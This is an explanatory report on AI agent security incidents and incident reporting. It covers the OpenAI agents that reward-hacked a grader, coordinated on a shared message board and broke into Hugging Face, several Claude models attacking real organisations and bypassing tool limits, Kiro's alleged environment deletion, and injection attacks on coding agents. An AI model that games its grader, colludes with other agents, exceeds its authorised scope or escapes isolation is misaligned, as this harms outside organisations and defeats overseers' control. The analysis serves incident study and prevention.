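| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new way to exchange messages | Did not notice |
| 10–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems | Investigated an alert, stopped the runs and connected the agents to Hugging Face |

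The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

The staff who investigated the June alert had worked out that agents were using the shared service as an improvised message board. Two groups inside OpenAI had seen the behaviour before the July response began, but the leaders of that response, who decided what to repair, did not know about the board or understand what the communication meant. OpenAI's technical report concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026),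 says they "should have".

Without that knowledge, the responders treated the problem as a break-in to one piece of software. They blocked the known weaknesses, removed a credential that many agents shared, and reported a flaw to the software's developer. The rebuild also erased the agents' messages. But agents in separate runs could still reach the service, the tasks still included many that no model had ever solved, and the research model had trained during the weeks when the message board and internet access were available. Erasing the messages could not undo whatever the model had learned from using them. On 8 July the agents got out through a flaw that the repair had not covered.

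Another intrusion occurred on 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. In a separate run, a different research model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the shared service.

### Reward hacking

OpenAI's explanation starts with how it trains agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes whatever led to a high score more likely. Reward hacking happens when a model gets the score in a way its developers did not intend. In earlier OpenAI research, an agent playing a boat-racing game kept circling to collect the same targets and never finished the race. The grader scores such a shortcut as if it were real success, so training reinforces it.

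OpenAI found more serious cases when it reviewed the training of the models involved. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it exploited a flaw in the test setup to copy the original and received a reward. According to OpenAI, this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. The company says it has patched most of the reward hacks it has observed, but they are hard to distinguish from acceptable shortcuts, which developers often want an agent to find.

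OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as looking for solutions online, but outside researchers whom OpenAI invited to study the incident found a different main motive. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they expected the grader to check whether they had used the specified weakness.

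In its blog post, OpenAI largely agrees and adds that its version of the grader never made that check. The agents could have submitted their answers days earlier and received full marks. Hiding the answers more carefully would have helped little, because the agents already had them.

The intrusion probably would not have happened without reward hacking, since an agent that attempted its task only in the permitted way would have had no reason to investigate the grader. But eliminating reward hacking is the least feasible remedy. OpenAI says that the behaviour occurs in all current frontier language models, and it aims to make it rarer and easier to detect rather than eliminate it.

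### Tasks that no model had solved

Before the incident, no OpenAI model had correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. By those figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task.

The 22% of tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved aren't necessarily impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be attacked through the specified weakness. That estimate is higher than 22% possibly because OpenAI's grader accepted answers obtained in other ways, so models could "solve" some tasks that were impossible as specified.

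The model's persistence added to the effect of hard tasks. OpenAI had trained the research model to keep working for a long time, and it allowed some agents to reason far more than its customers' agents can. Agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board. But agents stuck on hard tasks also tend to run for longer, so the effects of difficulty and time can't be fully separated in these records.

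Removing the unsolved tasks would probably have prevented this intrusion, because it would have eliminated most of the reason to seek help. But the underlying problem would have remained. The earliest incidents in May involved ordinary training tasks that were broken by accident, such as a spreadsheet exercise with links to files the agent couldn't open. OpenAI says it can't ensure that every task in a large training run works as intended. A more general remedy is to reward agents for stopping and reporting that a task is broken, which OpenAI says it is now doing more widely.

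### Communication between agents

OpenAI trains its models to divide up work using an official collaboration tool. It thinks this training carried over to situations without the tool, so that agents that found traces of other agents treated those agents as colleagues. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and about 700 that joined the attack. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Some agents ran experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others.

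Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as though it had permission. The exchange resembles prompt injection, except that no attacker wrote the text. But other agents read the same board and refused to take part.

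From the records, it seems a lone agent could have carried out part of the intrusion. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and, a day later, a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose private information. But it was probably searching at another agent's request, and a different agent was the first to run commands on those servers. Without the message board, a smaller break-in seems possible, but one of this size seems unlikely. Wijk and colleagues are cautious about how much the cooperation helped, since the agents also hindered one another and never found a general method for fooling the grader.

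This cause may be one of the easier ones to remove. In ROGUE-AI's partial replication, no agent asked others for help after a read-only service replaced the message board. This result is evidence for making that change, but the experiment used different models and a much simpler setting, so it doesn't prove that the change would have worked at OpenAI.

### Safeguards on internal evaluations

The evaluation ran without three safeguards that OpenAI's products have: standing instructions to stay within bounds, filters for dangerous requests, and a second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI also had monitors that check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not applied them to these runs.

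After the incident, OpenAI tested what the missing safeguards would have done. Adding the instructions and software from its products made agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The reviewing model flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record the company tested. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

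The hundredfold drop is the best evidence OpenAI offers about any single cause, because it comes from changing the agents' instructions and software and measuring the result. The finding is preliminary, and a drop of that size would not guarantee safety at this scale. One agent was enough to find the credentials, and if the 700 agents that joined the attack had been 100 times less likely to join, about seven would still have done so.

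The claim about monitoring is weaker. OpenAI improved its monitors using what it had learned from the incident, an advantage that no monitor would have had in July. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the staff who received the June alert decided that the run could continue. OpenAI has since required responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Monitoring together with that rule would probably have prevented the intrusion, but monitoring alone might not have.

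Stopping the run in June would also not have been enough by itself. The outage and repair in early July interrupted the evaluations, but the agents were on the internet again within a day of the restart. To prevent the recurrence, someone with authority over the restart needed to know why the agents had attacked the service.

### Was it an infrastructure failure?

Some security specialists see little new in the intrusion. *The robot did it* (2026), a July blog post from the security company Immersive Labs, calls it a fairly ordinary story of "weak isolation, over-scoped credentials" and too much freedom of movement inside the network. Much of what OpenAI later published fits that description. Many agents shared one credential, a service inside the supposedly isolated environment could be exploited to get out, and Hugging Face users had left their credentials in public.

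Hugging Face's first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), also concentrated on conventional weaknesses. It traces the break-in to flaws in how the company processed datasets that users upload. The intruder then moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face closed the flaws, replaced credentials and promised that a serious alert would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. These repairs would have blocked the route the agents took, but they might not have stopped the attack, because hundreds of agents were searching at once and found several separate flaws.

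Once the source of the intrusion was known, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said there had been "no malicious intent" by OpenAI (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*). He also asked OpenAI to release the details for others in the industry to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing resources for building cyber defences (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*).

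Better isolation would probably have prevented the July intrusion, since the agents depended on the shared service both to communicate and to reach the internet. OpenAI has now removed that service from the environment. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that OpenAI is wrong to treat the problem as mostly prosaic.

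The two sides are partly answering different questions. Isolation can protect outsiders from an agent that doesn't need the internet, such as the one in this evaluation. It is much less useful for an agent that browses the web or manages a customer's servers, which needs the access that isolation would remove. For those agents, the tendency to pursue a blocked goal by other means matters more.

A governance failure fits the missed warnings better than a purely technical one. OpenAI says that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs contributed to the incident, and it is setting clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Mowshowitz objects that the technical report includes none of the reasoning of OpenAI's employees. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether the staff who let the June run continue lacked information, lacked authority or judged the risk acceptable,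 and each would need a different fix. Public authorities may learn more, as *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the attorney general of Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident in August.

### Limits on the outside investigation

The outside investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Three of them spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, along with the messages. They took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

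The agreed scope covered 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the material examined dated from 7 July or later. It excluded the events in May, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's investigation and repairs, and how the behaviour arose in training. METR thinks the last of these is one of the central questions such an investigation should address, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

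The investigation gives strong evidence of what the agents did and wrote in the days around the attack. But the public has to rely on OpenAI's account for the sighting in May, the decision in June, the rise of reward hacking during training and the tests of missing safeguards.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that some of their drafting decisions were affected by a wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. A reader's comment on the forum copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, argues that nobody should call it independent when OpenAI had such control. The investigators don't appear to have been serving OpenAI's interests, since they published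 findings that agents knowingly joined an attack and tried to falsify their own records. Still, readers can infer less from what the report omits because OpenAI could remove material.

A further weakness is that Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, because the records were too long for three people to read. The model made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. They found no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule that out. At least 7% of the records also contained false entries that agents had made as experiments, although all the ones the investigators found were small and obvious. The investigators could not question the research model, because OpenAI had shut it down.

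### What one case cannot settle

OpenAI describes the intrusion as an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, long persistence and persuasive messages between agents. Its own chronology makes the combination look less rare, since agents had already shared messages and reached the internet in May and June. Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their models broke into real systems during testing. These reports suggest the problem extends beyond OpenAI, but they don't show that it has the same causes elsewhere.

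The case also doesn't show which cause mattered most, because reward hacking, unsolved tasks, the shared service and the missing safeguards were all present, and removing any one of them might have prevented the intrusion. It doesn't show how often agents in ordinary products behave this way either, because OpenAI had asked these agents to attack software, given some of them unusually long to do it, and launched tens of thousands of them.

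To separate the causes, researchers would have to rerun the evaluation in a secure copy of the environment, with only solvable tasks in one version, a read-only service in another and the usual safeguards in a third. OpenAI has run part of this experiment by restoring some safeguards. Nobody can currently run the rest on the model that drove the attack, because OpenAI has withdrawn access to it, even for its own researchers.

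## Disputed causes and missing details in incident reports

OpenAI and outside researchers published a long record of the Hugging Face intrusion, but after most incidents outsiders get only a short company statement or a news story based on unnamed sources. Some researchers think incidents recur because engineers elsewhere aren't told what caused earlier failures and so can't learn from them. If they are right, detailed reports should prevent repeats, and vague or mistaken ones should lead people to fix the wrong thing.

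### Kiro and the AWS outage

In December 2025, Cost Explorer, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) tool for tracking cloud spending, stopped working in one region. The Financial Times later blamed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to Reuters' February 2026 summary of the newspaper's report, engineers let Kiro make changes, it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI.

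The two sides disagree more about which cause matters than about what happened. Amazon doesn't deny that an AI tool was involved, but it called this "a coincidence" and said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", according to The Decoder. If the Financial Times is also right about Kiro's decision, the outage had the same two causes as the Replit deletion, and removing either would have prevented the outage.

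Amazon argues that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. A person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but that doesn't show that a person would have been as likely to do it. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To support the claim that AI was not to blame, Amazon would need to compare how often agents and engineers with the same permissions make destructive changes, and its statement doesn't include that comparison.

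The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If Amazon's diagnosis is correct, the remedy is narrower permissions. If Kiro's decision was the problem, Amazon would also need to make the agent ask before deleting anything, and other companies that use Kiro would need a warning. A senior Amazon employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" and that the outages were "entirely foreseeable". Amazon added "mandatory peer review for production access", which could address both causes, but The Stack points out that the company didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

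Outsiders can't settle the dispute. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, Amazon never released its internal report, and the Financial Times relied on four unnamed people. The number of incidents is also unclear. In its public statement, Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but The Decoder reports that Amazon said a second incident did not affect a customer-facing service. Both statements could be true if the second incident only had effects inside the company.

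### The Swedish television deletion

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that a production company had given an AI agent access to the server holding a finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*, and that the agent had deleted the season. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) repeated this in its headline, but the article added that the broadcaster, TV4, had confirmed only a technical breakdown and knew nothing about any AI involvement. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) gave TV4's explanation of human error and a failed backup below the headline, but its main text still attributed the deletion to an agent. A few days later, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that TV4 had investigated and found no AI involvement.

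TV4's account is more credible because it came after an investigation, but neither side has published its evidence. The most useful remedy in this case is a working backup, which would have saved the season whether a person or an agent deleted it. Keeping agents off the server would not have helped if a person made the mistake. A company that read only the first story might ban agents without ever testing its backups.

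### How Anthropic changed its explanation

A company with complete records can also misjudge a cause at first. After OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its cybersecurity evaluation runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems.

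In each evaluation, Claude had to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other and left the connection open.

| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
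| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package that 15 real systems installed, and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems | Concluded that it was in a simulation |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so Anthropic took about three months to find it. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

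All four incidents happened in evaluations built by the same partner. If anyone had noticed the January incident at the time, they could have found the open connection before April. Better reporting alone would not have helped, because nobody knew there was an incident to report.

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. On this account, Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic revised this view and conceded that it had relied too heavily on Claude's statements about what it believed.

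The revision came partly from experiments in which researchers restarted the models at different points in the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when it had clearer evidence that its surroundings were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify its actions, and "recklessness", in which it keeps trying to finish a task even when this could cause harm.

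Anthropic expressed cautious optimism in July, partly because its newest model, Mythos 5, had stopped attacking by itself. But in the experiments, Mythos 5 usually continued the attack when researchers restarted it. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Clear limits in the prompt might have stopped Opus 4.7, while Mythos 5 seemed to need different training or a control outside the model.

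Many of Anthropic's changes address the operational failure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes stronger isolation and a program that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside evaluators must now check the isolation before every evaluation and confirm that the task is solvable. They must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false.

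The later diagnosis also led Anthropic to add pre-release tests for the two behaviours, including a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution. Anthropic found that a new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A company that copied only the repairs suggested by the July report would not have learned about this weakness.

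Closing the accidental connection was not a complete remedy. In a separate incident, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

### What Anthropic withheld in October

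Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers actions that the company considers much less severe. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal, briefed the White House, and notified each agency.

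Anthropic did not name the organisations and gave less detail than it otherwise would have, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Secrecy is reasonable while a website still has an exploitable flaw, but it also prevents other developers from checking whether their agents could get around the same kind of restriction. Publishing a fuller account once the flaw is fixed would reduce this conflict, although an organisation might still not want to be named.

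### Why some flaws get no public notice

A vendor can also repair a flaw without telling its customers or competitors. In 2026 the researcher Aonan Guan reported that text in a code repository could hijack coding agents from three companies. All three reportedly paid Guan a bounty but issued no public advisory or CVE. Without a notice, customers running an older version may not know they need to update, and developers of similar agents may not know to test for the same attack.

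CVEs suit flaws that a vendor can locate in a product and repair. A model's tendency to follow injected text is harder to describe as a CVE because it appears only some of the time, varies with the wording and the model, and may remain after the vendor closes one route of attack. Pustozerova and colleagues add that every part of an agent may work as expected while the combination is vulnerable, so there may be no single faulty component to name.

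These difficulties don't fully explain why some incidents have no CVE. EchoLeak and Reprompt both have one, although both attacks depended partly on how a model responded to text. EchoLeak got one even though customers had nothing to install. Companies can therefore use the CVE system for a specific attack on a specific product, even if it can't record the general weakness behind it.

### What a useful report would contain

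*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides causes into three groups. System factors include the model's training and the software around it. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the text the agent reads. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. One incident can have causes from all three groups, so an investigator using this scheme could name both Kiro's decision and its permissions as causes.

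Public accounts of AI security incidents tend to leave out evidence about the cause and the repair. Accounts of EchoLeak, for example, describe the attack in detail, but Ezell and colleagues point out that they don't establish why Copilot obeyed the commands in the email. It may have failed to distinguish them from the user's request, or it may have recognized the difference and obeyed anyway. To find out, investigators would need Copilot's activity logs and reasoning. They would also need records of its defences and of Microsoft's repair to judge whether the repair was adequate.

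Ezell and colleagues propose publishing only part of this information. A report would name the exact version of the system, describe its tools and include activity logs with sensitive parts removed. The developer would keep the full logs and share them with investigators on request.

Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts to propose a more detailed list for security incidents involving agents. Several entries distinguish what an agent could do from what it did. The table applies some of these entries to the AWS outage.

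| Detail in the report | What it could establish about the outage |
|---|---|
| Autonomy allowed by design, and autonomy in practice | Whether Kiro should have asked before deleting anything, and whether anyone approved the deletion |
| Tools available, and tools used | What else Kiro could have changed, and which command caused the outage |
| The agent's identity and login tokens | Whether Kiro used the engineer's permissions or its own |
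| Chain of delegation | Who requested the work, and whether another agent passed it on |
| Messages and reasoning | What the engineer asked for, and what Kiro had read about the environment |

A report can include only what somebody recorded, and many agents log little detail. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a research agent that produced a false answer after reading a poisoned document. An analyst could use the agent's log to rule out a manipulated web page or an error by the model, but not to identify which part of the program had loaded the document. That left 1,518 possible places in the code, which would take hours to check by hand.

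Cai and colleagues built a tool that narrowed the search to the correct place in each of eight attack incidents. It works on applications whose code fixes the order of steps, but not on agents like OpenClaw that choose their next step as they go. For those agents, developers would have to rely more on good records made at the time.

Those records may also be deleted too soon. EU law requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, which Pustozerova and colleagues warn may be too short for an attack that develops slowly. Anthropic found its January incident in August. A company that kept logs for only six months might have deleted the evidence by then.

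Keeping and sharing more information has its own risks. Logs can contain personal data and trade secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that an attacker who knows the reporting format could design an attack that the report would not reveal, or attack a company to force it to disclose confidential information.

### Legal duties and the example of aviation

Since 2 August 2026, Article 73 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to report serious incidents, but this duty covers few of the incidents discussed so far. The EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

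A compromise triggers the duty to report only if it causes harm. Pustozerova and colleagues conclude that flaws such as EchoLeak fall outside Article 73 unless they cause harm of the kind the Act defines. The duty could therefore exclude the warnings that would be most useful before anyone gets hurt. If a coding agent deleted a customer's database, the incident would have to be reported only if the agent counted as a high-risk system and the loss met the Act's definition of harm.

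A separate EU code of practice covers serious incidents involving general-purpose models that the EU considers a systemic risk. A 2025 draft asked developers for the chain of events and a root cause analysis. Ezell and colleagues objected that the EU had not explained how to conduct that analysis or what information to use. Without a common method, one company could end its analysis at "misconfigured access" while another also examined the agent's decision.

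European aviation law combines mandatory and voluntary reporting. It requires authorities to remove identifying details and protects people from punishment for reporting. Pustozerova and colleagues cite this as evidence that people can be required to report incidents and still be treated fairly. Similar protection might have let Amazon's engineers describe the Kiro incident to investigators, and the public account might then not have depended on a newspaper's unnamed sources.

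Aviation investigators also look beyond the last mistake. Ezell and colleagues describe a classification with four levels, each of which suggests a different fix: the unsafe act, the conditions that preceded it, the supervision and the organisation. In Anthropic's incidents, these would be Claude's attack on a real company, the false statement in the prompt, the lack of live monitoring and the misunderstanding with Irregular, respectively.

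AI developers can't copy aviation's system directly, because they have no established, secure way to share sensitive records of agent incidents. Regulators may also lack the expertise to analyse those records. And companies can replace a model within months, so a lesson about one model's behaviour may go out of date much sooner than one about permissions or backups.

### Independent investigations

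METR wants developers to keep systematic records of incidents and to have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators should find out which safeguards were active, whether the agent deceived anyone, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also wants them to trace how training produced the behaviour and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

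A company's report is not enough to answer these questions. METR asks that investigators be able to run the models, interview staff, read complete records and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour changes. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts from a narrower inquiry sooner.

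Anthropic has agreed to an investigation by METR that meets some of these conditions. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, compared with the six days that outside researchers spent at OpenAI. It allows employees to share confidential information and covers records from outside the period of the incidents, which matters because the January incident fell outside the period Anthropic first described.

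### Does better reporting reduce repeat incidents?

Neither Ezell and colleagues nor Pustozerova and colleagues test whether their proposals would make incidents less common. The clearest evidence that disclosure helps is Anthropic's July review, which began two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the day the review began. OpenAI's disclosure therefore led Anthropic to find break-ins it had missed and to close the connection that made them possible.

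OpenAI did not publish its technical report until late August, so a short, prompt notice was enough to start this review. That suggests companies should announce an incident early and investigate it fully afterwards. Disclosure improved detection and prompted repairs in this case, but the case doesn't show that similar break-ins became less frequent.

Copilot's history is evidence against the idea that missing information is the main problem. EchoLeak had a detailed public account, and Microsoft had far more information than the public did, yet researchers later found related flaws in the same product. LiteLLM's staff also knew about an exposed key months before an attacker used it. Poor public reporting can't explain why an organisation fails to act on what it already knows. It better explains why incidents recur across companies, such as when another company makes Replit's mistake because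 nobody there has heard of it.

Researchers could check whether companies learn from each other's incident reports by recreating a newly reported incident. They would test other companies' products on it, with their usual permissions, before and after the details became public. They would also need to test similar failures that had not been publicised, since products may improve for other reasons. If products improved more on the publicised failures, that would be evidence that companies had learned from the report. Counting incidents before and after a new reporting rule would be a poor test, because the rule would bring more incidents to light, so the count could rise even if agents were causing less harm.

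## Rapid deployment: the economic argument and company surveys

LiteLLM's staff knew about an exposed key for five months before an attacker used it, and vendors sell agents they know will sometimes follow injected instructions. People who blame rapid deployment say competition makes such choices profitable. Fred Rica of the consultancy BDO USA made a common version of this complaint in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026), saying that agents have developed so quickly that "the guardrails and the controls are still lagging". Economists have a more precise version, which predicts when a company will release a product with flaws it could have fixed.

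### Why early release can pay

Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) argues that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. One of its examples is fraud at cash machines. In the United States, a bank had to prove that a customer who disputed a withdrawal was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and suffered much more fraud, even though they spent more on security than American banks did.

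Anderson also explains why software companies hurry. A program becomes more valuable as more people use it, extra copies cost almost nothing, and customers find it expensive to switch. These conditions favour one dominant company, so being early to market matters a great deal. Anderson therefore considers it rational to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

Suppose a company can release an agent now or spend another week fixing it. Releasing now earns an extra $1 million but causes $5 million in expected losses that the week's work would have prevented. The company bears 10% of those losses, and its customers and others bear the rest.

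| | Gain | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | $1 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million better off |
| Everyone together | $1 million | $5 million | $4 million worse off |

The company gains by releasing early even if it knows all these figures. It would wait only if it bore more than 20% of the losses. If waiting also meant losing $3 million in future sales to a rival, early release would be worth $4 million to the company, and it would wait only if it bore more than 80% of the losses. The example leaves out the benefit to customers of getting the agent a week sooner. If that benefit exceeded $4 million, early release would also be better overall.

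Customers could change this calculation by paying more for secure products, but they often can't tell which products are secure. Anderson illustrates the problem with a used-car market that has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart will offer about $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $1,000. A company that spends heavily on securing its agent has the same kind of problem if customers can't see the result, and few developers publish safety tests of their agents.

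Strong security can also make a product less attractive. Anderson observes that most applications on Windows NT ran with administrator privileges or needed equally dangerous services, because strict controls would have made developers' work harder. The same incentive could explain why agents get broad permissions, since an agent with access to everything is easier to set up and demonstrate.

Anderson's argument may apply less strongly to agents because a customer can sometimes replace the model inside an agent without rebuilding the tools around it, which weakens the advantage of being first to market. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) nevertheless describes the same incentives in AI. It warns that a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor, and that companies have less reason to prevent harm that is hard to trace back to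 them.

### Accidents that care may not prevent

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a different explanation after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. His summary of the theory, *Accidents, Normal*, attributes the accident to four failures, each of which the operators could easily have handled on its own. Together the failures produced misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

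Perrow expects such accidents where a system is both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system can affect one another in ways its designers did not foresee. In a tightly coupled system, a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because staff can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. An agent connected to a mailbox, a payment service and a live database could have both properties, especially if it acts without waiting for approval.

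Anderson's account predicts fewer incidents when companies bear more of the losses. Perrow's predicts that some accidents will continue however careful the company is, and that reducing them requires simpler connections between parts and more time to intervene. Extra safeguards may not help, because they add parts that can fail or interact. Supporters of a rival theory, high reliability theory, have more faith in training, learning from experience and making safety a goal at every level of an organisation.

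*Accidents, Normal* attributes only rare "system accidents" to this mechanism and describes preventable component failures as far more common. Perrow blames these failures partly on pressure to produce and on companies passing risk to the public, so he largely agrees with Anderson about them.

Most of the agent incidents described in detail resemble preventable failures. An experienced engineer could have foreseen the danger of Replit's shared database or LiteLLM's exposed key. The Hugging Face intrusion looks more like a system accident, because it combined unsolved tasks, a shared service and agents trained to cooperate. But OpenAI's staff had seen agents exchanging messages before the attack, so they could have foreseen at least part of how these factors would interact.

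*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues that giving AI a wider role will make systems harder for their operators to understand and so cause more of what Perrow calls normal accidents. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more cautious and says that anyone who applies Perrow's theory to a particular AI system must show which interactions matter, rather than just call the agent "complex".

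*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes a third possibility, in which nobody knowingly accepts a bad risk. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers had repeatedly seen damage to its seals. Each safe flight made the damage seem more acceptable, and delays pressed managers to launch. Eventually the engineers who wanted to wait had to prove that a launch was unsafe. Making a company pay for its accidents may achieve little when its managers believe that no accident is coming.

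Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies face the same pressures, and recommend giving safety staff the power to stop a release. They rely mostly on analogies with three disasters, and acknowledge that these cases don't show how often such pressures lead to failure. A study of organisations that took similar shortcuts without a disaster would help to estimate how often they do.

### What company surveys measure

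The best-known survey evidence comes from IBM's annual study of data breaches. The 2025 report, quoted in American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach*, blamed "do-it-now AI adoption" for companies skipping security. The latest study (IBM, 2026), which the Ponemon Institute conducted and IBM sponsored and analysed, covers 602 organisations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. The table combines its results with those of IBM (2025), using the comparison in Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026).

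| Finding | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations in the study | 600 | 602 |
| Had an incident involving an AI model or application | 13% | 21% |
| Of those, lacked proper AI access controls | 97% | 92% |
| Had a finished policy for governing AI | 37% | 32% |
| Reported a strict approval process for deploying AI | 45% | 38% |
| Reported adversarial testing of AI | 22% | 25% |

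These figures fit the rapid deployment explanation. Incidents rose while approval processes became less common, and 43% of organisations in the 2026 study had an incident involving AI tools that staff used without approval, up from 20%. But each year's study uses a different sample, so the figures don't show that any company weakened its controls. Every organisation in the study had already suffered a breach, so the 21% that had an AI incident is a share of breached organisations, not of all companies.

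It is also unclear which organisations the approval figures cover. IBM's 2025 announcement reports that 34% of organisations with a finished AI policy audited for unapproved AI, a result from the same list. If the approval figures are also shares of that group, only about 17% of all organisations in the 2025 study and 12% in the 2026 study had a strict approval process. Either way, the rest may have had a less strict process, so the survey doesn't establish that they released AI before any security review.

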